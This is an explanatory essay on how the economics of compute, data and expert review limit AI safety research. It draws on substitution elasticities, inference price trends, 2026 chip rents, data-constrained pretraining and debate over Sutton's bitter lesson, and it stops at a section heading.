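# How cheaper compute and synthetic data change what limits AI safety research

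## What it means for a constraint to limit a research agenda

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. It makes up much of technical AI safety, and a lot of it is experimental. For example, a team might ask whether a language model tells people what they want to hear. To find out, the team collects training data, trains a few versions of the model, runs each version on thousands of questions, and pays people to label the answers as honest or flattering. Someone experienced then checks whether the result means what it appears to mean.

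An AI safety research project needs several inputs at once. It needs compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. It also needs training data, human labels, and time from researchers to run experiments and from experts to review them. The researchers need access to models, and a handful of companies own the strongest ones. The project also needs calendar time, because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

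Every research agenda rests on an assumption, often unstated, about which of these inputs is scarce. For example, methods that learn more from each human label are valuable when labels are expensive. Compute and data have since become much cheaper in some respects and more expensive in others, so the old assumptions need checking.

People in AI safety already complain of a shortage of senior people who can supervise others, which money does not easily fix. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It reported that this shortage was a major bottleneck for technical organisations, since each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops. Interviewees also said that outsiders cannot study the work of fitting safety methods into production systems at the leading AI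 companies. These findings are based on interviewees' impressions rather than measurements.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

The binding constraint is the input that currently limits output, so adding more of any other input barely changes output. The shadow price of an input is the gain in output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged.

An imaginary team needs 100 GPU-hours, 500 labels and 20 hours of expert review for each finding. A GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computation.

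| Input | Needed per finding | Monthly supply | Findings the supply allows | The same, with compute ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours | 10 | 100 |
| Labels | 500 | 20,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Expert review | 20 hours | 400 hours | 20 | 20 |

The team produces 10 findings a month because compute runs out first. One more GPU-hour adds a hundredth of a finding, but an extra label or review hour doesn't increase the number of findings.

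If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys 10,000 GPU-hours. Output only doubles, to 20 findings, because the reviewers have no hours left. Compute stops being the constraint at 2,000 GPU-hours, and the other 8,000 go unused. The shadow price of a GPU-hour falls to zero, while that of a review hour rises from zero to a twentieth of a finding. The size of the gain depends on how much more output the next-scarcest input allows, so a hundredfold fall in the price of compute would also have given 20 findings.

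If a team with too few reviewers for its chips could buy every input freely, it would move money from chips to reviewers until the last dollar spent on either bought the same amount of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how far AI systems can speed up AI research, write this condition as p = μ × ∂R/∂X, where p is an input's price, ∂R/∂X is the extra research from one more unit of it, and μ is the cost of one more unit of research, which is the same for every input. When shadow prices stay lopsided, the likely reason is that money cannot quickly buy more of the scarce input. Experienced reviewers may well be such an input.

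### When one input can stand in for another

Fixed recipes are too rigid a picture of research. A team short of compute can think harder before each run, or try the idea on a small model first. Economists describe this kind of flexibility with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For compute K and research labour L it reads:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

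The weight γ reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. The formula reduces to the fixed recipe of the example at σ = 0 and to the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), at σ = 1.

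Suppose compute and staff have equal weight and start in balance, and a lab then gets ten times the compute with the same staff. Output does not change if σ is 0. It rises to 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times if σ is 1, and 4.3 times if σ is 2.

Complements also imply a ceiling. The research organisation Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much faster AI software could improve if labs had unlimited research labour but no additional compute, again with equal weights:

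| ρ | σ | Highest possible speed, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

Small differences in σ matter enormously near 1, which is unfortunate, because nobody can measure σ that precisely.

Amdahl's law describes a similar ceiling for work that consists of separate steps. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, formulated it for parallel computers in the 1960s. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. However much faster that 80% goes, the whole goes at most five times faster, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

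Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a looser version of Amdahl's law. AI can do a share α of research tasks, human researchers move to the remaining tasks, and σ measures how well output on one task makes up for a lack of output on another. With unlimited AI labour, research output can grow by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If α = 0.8, this limit is five at σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and about 62 at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. The limit is five only if extra output on the fast tasks never compensates for the slow ones. That assumption looks fairly realistic for running and checking experiments, because a thousand unchecked results are a poor replacement for one that a competent person has checked.

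Progress can look unlimited before its limit becomes visible. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where two processes are necessary and AI improves only one. Total efficiency rises at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for nearly all the cost. They call such episodes "growth spurts".

### How far labour and compute substitute in AI research

The published estimates come from AI research in general, not from alignment research. Most of the papers examine whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips.

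For a long time modellers picked a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it to 1 and then tested how much the results depended on that choice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) made the extreme assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Others used estimates from manufacturing, one of which is 0.7 for labour and capital. Forethought objects that the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of only about two in such studies, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. It also objects that a washing-machine factory has nothing like a small-scale trial run. Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, relying on the intuition that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, but concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

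Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

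They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's newest models. On the same data, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

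Both results follow from the same history. Compute became far cheaper per unit relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of spending, which is how buyers treat substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do with complements. So the disagreement is largely about what researchers need compute for. If lessons from small runs carry over to large models, raw compute is the right unit and clever researchers can get by with less of it. If the lessons don't carry over, only large experiments count.

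Forethought has a decent argument against the strict version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure that progress has been steady, because they consider the evidence for it quite weak.

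The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 90% of its research and development compute into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it could distort the estimate a lot if the true ratio drifted. The substitutes result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, the estimate drops to 0.89, which indicates complements. Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine that includes both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as "inconclusive".

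In the middle case, where σ is 1, adding researchers alone can raise research effort without limit, but the gains are small. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at a leading lab. This gives labour an exponent of one-third, so doubling the number of researchers alone raises research effort by only about 26%. They therefore divide their estimates of the returns to AI research by three, which puts all of them below the level at which progress could become self-sustaining.

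Researchers' expectations are somewhat lower than Forethought's. In interviews for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, with compute for experiments as the likely bottleneck. If we treat those guesses as ceilings in the table above, they correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.8. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, better automated coding matters less as a lab runs short of compute for experiments. Its creators say that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

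Substitutability can also change, because researchers can look for ways around a shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several, including better extrapolation from small experiments and a shift towards approaches that need less compute. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, provides a rare direct measurement of this kind of substitution. When Claude Opus 5.0 did more thinking than its normal maximum, its experiments used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect. If the estimate is right, the extra thinking makes sense mainly for a team that cannot buy more compute.

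Calendar time is a separate limit on research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research effort equals either the raw inputs or the capacity to divide the work, do the pieces at the same time and recombine them, whichever is smaller. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order.

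Studies that provide better evidence would not be hard to design. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A safety team could ask itself the same questions, and also how much more progress it would make with twice the labels or twice the expert review.

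### If the input were free

Estimates of σ vary too widely, from zero to 2.6, to show how much a particular safety agenda gains from cheap compute. A cruder but more useful test is to ask which parts of the agenda would become unnecessary if a given input were free, and which would remain.

A research agenda on training models from human judgements might include work on training them well with few labels, which would be unnecessary if labels were free. It might also include work on whether the people giving the labels can spot an error in a long technical argument. Free labels would not help with that, because people who miss the error would still give mistaken labels, however many they gave.

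The test uses "free" rather than "cheaper" because a lower price might still be too high, whereas any problem that remains at a price of zero must have another cause. But a free input can replace a scarce one. With free compute, the imaginary team could have a model write its labels and would need fewer people for that work. It would still need someone to confirm that the model's labels were right, and its reviewers were already fully booked at 20 findings a month.

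## How the supply of compute and data has changed

The imaginary team with too few GPU-hours saw the price of compute fall tenfold at a stroke. Real teams face at least four different prices that people call the price of compute, and these have moved in different directions:

- the price of a calculation on a newly bought chip
- the hourly rent of a particular chip
- the price of a fixed level of performance, such as a given exam score
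- the price of using the best model on the market

Chips improve slowly by the standards of the field. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) puts the fall in hardware costs at about 30% a year, using a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, a calculation takes more than six years to become ten times cheaper. The dramatic price falls that people quote come mostly from factors other than cheaper hardware.

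### The price of a fixed level of performance

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Prices per token can mislead because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark, or standard test, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

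For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a given score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious user would ignore the rest.

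| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without the effect of cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For software, the interval is so wide that the price may have risen.

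The open-weight columns help explain the fall. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. After the correction for cheaper chips, a fall by a factor of about 3 a year remains, which Gundlach and colleagues take as their estimate of progress in algorithms. They define algorithms broadly, to include better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs.

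That estimate depends heavily on which models are counted. Across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, including those that were poor value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Cheaper chips alone would have produced a bigger fall, so this figure shows no savings from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the developers of the poor-value models were optimising for something else, such as speed. That seems reasonable, but it means the big savings go to teams that choose their models carefully and whose work resembles a benchmark.

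The savings also vary with performance level. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 per year for the lowest.

### The price of the best model

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can be true because each new record tends to come from a larger model, or one that reasons for longer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

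Some apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. On GPQA-Diamond, holding the price constant roughly halves the yearly improvement in scores among the best-value models. It makes much less difference on the other two benchmarks. This may be because mathematics and coding have gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. This kind of training doesn't directly raise the price of an answer.

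The philosopher Toby Ord is less optimistic about reinforcement learning. He argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but long outputs cost money every time a model produces them. Ord also estimates, from a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the chart, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from training was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two successive hundredfold increases.

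In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that inference costs can be significant at first but doubts that they last. For example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but only about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell less sharply than the token count, by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. Epoch AI's overall estimate is that costs fall by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year, which matches the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. If a new ability cost $50,000 per use at launch, a tenfold fall each year would bring it down to $500 after two years.

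Epoch AI also thinks the figure of 10,000 is based on too little evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and the slopes come from a few data points. In a separate experiment at a much smaller scale, changing the training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its argument. Below some size, a model may be unable to work well as a general agent, however well it is distilled from a larger model. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. This matters for safety teams because they often want to study brittle behaviour in unusual situations.

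The two sides are partly describing different customers. Customers who need a particular ability can wait for it to become cheap, but those who need the newest model pay the launch price every time. Epoch AI's evidence gives no reason to expect launch prices to fall.

### Chip rents in 2026

Many researchers need chips rather than tokens. To train a model or inspect its internal computations, they usually have to run it themselves, often on rented chips. Ornn, a platform for trading compute, tracks the hourly rents of Nvidia's H100, the later H200 and the still newer B200:

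| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Early December | – | – | $8.92 |

The spring figures, which are the B200's price and its premium over the H200, come from the investor Tunguz. The September prices come from a Korean news story, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the December price comes from a Ukrainian one, Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*.

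The rise in H100 rents is unusual because old chips normally lose value. The H100 was four years old in September, yet its rent had risen 22% in a month. According to 정, companies that could not get enough of the newest chips used older ones instead.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Ornn's B200 price rose by 40% in the three months to December, but the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a rise of only 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62. Rental indexes differ in what they count. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes surveys of cloud companies and their customers that cover contracts ranging from on-demand rentals to five-year terms. Advertised prices can also differ from the prices of completed rentals. In mid-October, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53 an hour, while an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With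 Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Ornn's December price for the B200 was almost four times its March price, even if rents were falling in places. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but Сизов quotes an Ornn executive who saw only a small, one-off dip after new restrictions on serving Chinese customers. The head of one cloud company guessed that the restrictions might return about a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, too little to cause a serious glut.

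Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, before this rise. If algorithms kept improving at their estimated rate of 3 times a year, the computation needed for a given score would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3 over the nine months from March to December. Ornn's B200 rent rose by a factor of 3.9 in those months, so a team renting B200s by the hour would have paid about 1.7 times as much for the same score. This calculation is rough, because March may have been an unusually cheap month, and a team with a long contract would have escaped most of the increase. Whether a team can expect fixed performance to keep getting 5 to 10 times cheaper every year therefore partly depends on how it buys computation.

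Teams that query a model through a company's API seem to have faced better price changes in 2026 than teams that had to rent chips to study a model's internals. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions that year. Since rents rose, tokens became cheaper. Providers may have learned to produce more tokens per chip, or accepted thinner margins.

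### The stock of human text

Models learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. Most of that text comes from the web, where people wrote it for other reasons, so for years the supply seemed practically unlimited.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI challenged that assumption in *Will we run out of data?*. The first version, in 2022, forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

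The tenfold uncertainty about the stock has little effect on the forecast because demand grows so quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth of about fourfold for pretraining compute and only 3% for web text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, four times the compute calls for a model twice as large and twice as much text. If demand doubles every year while supply grows by 3%, a stock ten times larger lasts only about three and a half years longer.

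December 2026 falls inside the forecast window, but nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether those companies have reached the limit, because they rarely disclose how much text they use. In June 2026, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described a shortage of text as something pretraining was "likely to enter". The limit is also gradual. Earlier experiments found that training on the same text for a few passes was almost as good as training on fresh text, with diminishing returns after that.

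### Pretraining with fixed text and unlimited compute

If compute keeps growing faster than text, it will matter how much extra compute can make up for limited text. Kim and colleagues tested this at a small scale, using only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they could use. They measured success by the loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

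The researchers first tried the obvious approach of repeating the text and making the model larger. Repetition initially helped, but after too many passes the model began to overfit, learning details of its training text that did not carry over to new text, and the loss rose again. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss this approach could reach was 3.75.

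Next they turned to regularisation, which means discouraging a model from memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times stronger. With that change, larger models were reliably better, and the loss followed a scaling law:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

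N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term approaches zero, so 3.43 is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues compare methods by this limit because they assume compute is not a constraint.

They then trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several smaller models instead of using one large model. Each model was trained on the same text, but with a different random starting point and order of documents. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn one useful pattern where several exist, while separately trained models learn different ones. The individual models can also overfit more than usual, with extra passes over the text and less weight decay, because they make different mistakes, which averaging reduces.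 The predicted loss for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17.

| Method | Predicted best loss | Text the standard approach would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| The same, with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| The same, with ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last step was distillation, because running an ensemble takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained one new model on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a model could also improve on a teacher of its own size. Including the original text mattered because training on a model's own output can make the next model worse, which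 is a general risk with synthetic data.

The fivefold gain is an extrapolation to infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as if it had been given 3.75 times as much text. Training it took about 16 passes over the text and roughly 11,000 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule prescribes for the same 200 million tokens. With compute growing 4 times a year, an increase of that size takes almost seven years.

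Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, so they predict that the improvement will persist at larger scales. Applying that prediction to the whole stock of human text means extrapolating a long way from four data points, because the stock is almost 200,000 times larger than their biggest training set. Even if the full fivefold gain held at that scale, demand that doubles every year would use it up in about two and a half years.

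Kim and colleagues' most relevant result for safety research may be one on specialised text, because safety teams often have a small, carefully chosen dataset that they would struggle to make ten times larger. The researchers gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters extra training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the model trained on more text used its original training settings. On the smaller dataset, smaller training batches alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

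Xu and colleagues took the work on regularisation further in June 2026. Besides the usual training on clean text, their models also had to predict the next token when random parts of the preceding text were hidden. The total loss was:

L = L(clean text) + λ × L(masked text)

The weight λ sets how much the masked text counts. Masking makes it harder for the model to rely on incidental details of a particular document. When added to strong weight decay, it helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. It helped at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on computer code as well as web text. The largest models gained most, but even their loss fell only from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues also report a gain of 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions. That gain is weak evidence that masking helps, because the model without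 masking had scored 45%, worse than random guessing.

Their experiments also show how a weak baseline can mislead. Earlier papers had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked text, beat ordinary models when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, so most of the supposed advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

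To predict how much more text would help, Xu and colleagues needed a different scaling law. Chinchilla's adds separate terms for model size and text, so it implies that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. In their experiments it hurt large models more. Their alternative, SoftQ, combines the two inputs:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

N is again the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to models trained on at most 300 million tokens, then predicted the loss at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's law. The expression in brackets has the same form as the CES function with an elasticity below 1, so model size and text behave as complements. Clever methods let a developer get more out of the same text, but beyond some point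 a larger model gains little without more text.

### Which safety work has become cheaper

Cheaper compute has been most useful for studying abilities that models have had for a while. Between April 2024 and November 2025, a team that needed a fixed level of performance could run roughly 5 to 10 times as many tests each year on the same budget if it chose its models well. Teams that bought tokens probably kept some of that advantage in 2026, but teams that rented chips by the hour may have gotten less for their money than before.

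The cost of working on the strongest models rose, and a team cannot always avoid that work by waiting. If a company plans to release a model next month, learning a year from now that the model deceives its users would be of little help.

The supply of human text has not grown as much as the supply of compute. In small experiments, extra compute can make a given amount of text as useful as two to four times as much text, which mostly benefits organisations with far more compute than text. The same methods might help a safety team get more from a small set of human judgements, although a model trained on a mistaken label 16 times may learn the mistake more thoroughly.

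The value of research on inexpensive models depends on whether its findings also hold for expensive ones. A team can now afford to study the abilities that models had last year in great detail, but it still has to pay to use this year's best model to find any dangerous behaviour that first appears there.

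## The bitter lesson and what it recommends for safety research

Cheaper compute helps a research agenda only if its methods can turn extra compute into better results. The best-known argument for choosing such methods comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

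### Sutton's argument

Researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Within slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and designs that save it lose most of their value.

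Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, but its programs also learned to predict who would win from a given position by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later extended the statistical approach. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

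In each case, human knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that used more computation. Sutton says that knowledge and computation need not conflict but do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and recommends building in only the ability to make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

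The premise that compute gets cheaper fits AI companies better than safety teams. Most of the growth in pretraining compute has come from higher spending, not from cheaper chips. A safety team with a flat budget benefits only from cheaper chips, so it would have to wait much longer than a typical project lasts to get ten times the computation.

### Human design, energy and data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the process. For example, networks that label images use convolution, a structure people designed so that a network recognises an object anywhere in the picture. Making the network learn this instead would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they put their knowledge into the labels when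 they label millions of images. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

Sutton partly anticipated the point about convolution, writing that modern vision systems keep little beyond convolution and a few kinds of invariance. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a sensible middle position, which is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. But Brooks's broader point stands, and it matters for safety. If a team replaces hand-written rules with a trained classifier, someone still has to decide which examples count as harmful. Experts choose and check data instead of writing rules, and this may take them just as many hours.

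Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Hardware prices have since fallen faster than that suggests, halving about every two years. Brooks's concern about energy use has held up better. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Oak Lab, a company Sutton recently co-founded, wants to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts.

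Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Sutton had neglected data. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, a newsletter, summarises Welling's reply, which starts from the bias-variance tradeoff. For a model that predicts a number, the expected squared error is:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from the model's built-in assumptions, and variance is error from which examples happen to be in the training set. More data reduces variance. So do stronger assumptions, but they add bias if they are wrong. Researchers can therefore drop most of their assumptions when they have plenty of data, but need human knowledge to fill the gaps when they have too little. Welling's example was the self-driving car, which needs some built-in understanding of physics because compute can't solve most of its problems.

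Sutton's strongest examples fit Welling's argument fairly well, because a chess or Go program can generate unlimited data by playing itself. Where data is limited, the dispute continues. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how atoms interact, treats it as unsettled whether researchers should build in more physics or collect more data. Symmetries and conservation laws are attractive assumptions to build in because they are true, so they reduce variance without adding bias.

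Welling's remedy is harder to apply in safety research, where data is often scarce, especially on rare and serious failures, and few assumptions are as dependable as a conservation law. Compute can partly make up for the lack of data, as the small pretraining experiments with ensembles and strong weight decay showed, but it cannot provide examples of a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

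Sutton doubts that his essay is a reason to build ever larger language models, though many people cite it as one. In a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that they might reach the limits of the data. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

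Patel responded that a language model could start with what people have written, then learn from experience by trying tasks and getting rewards. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting with human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it. Patel also pointed to language models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after this kind of training. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, since a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

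By August 2026 Sutton had a more balanced view. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they enabled enormous scaling but the internet's finite data eventually limits them. He called synthetic data "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, Oak Lab's other founder, said that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. The interviewer objected that a developer can measure which dataset improves the model most. Javed replied that the supply of data still depends on engineers and would stop if they went on holiday.

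That objection is weakest where a computer can check the results. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data...* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and code, where a program can discard wrong answers without an expert's help. The objection is stronger for data about what people think or want.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, goes further than Sutton and argues that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. Programs can generate game data on their own, but people had to write the text that language models learn from, and models that produce synthetic text learned from that same human writing. Developers now select training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand.

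The dispute doesn't change what happened in chess and Go, but it weakens the lesson as a forecast. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

### Choosing problems that scaling will not solve

Safety researchers have drawn two different recommendations from the lesson, one about which problems to work on and one about which solutions to prefer.

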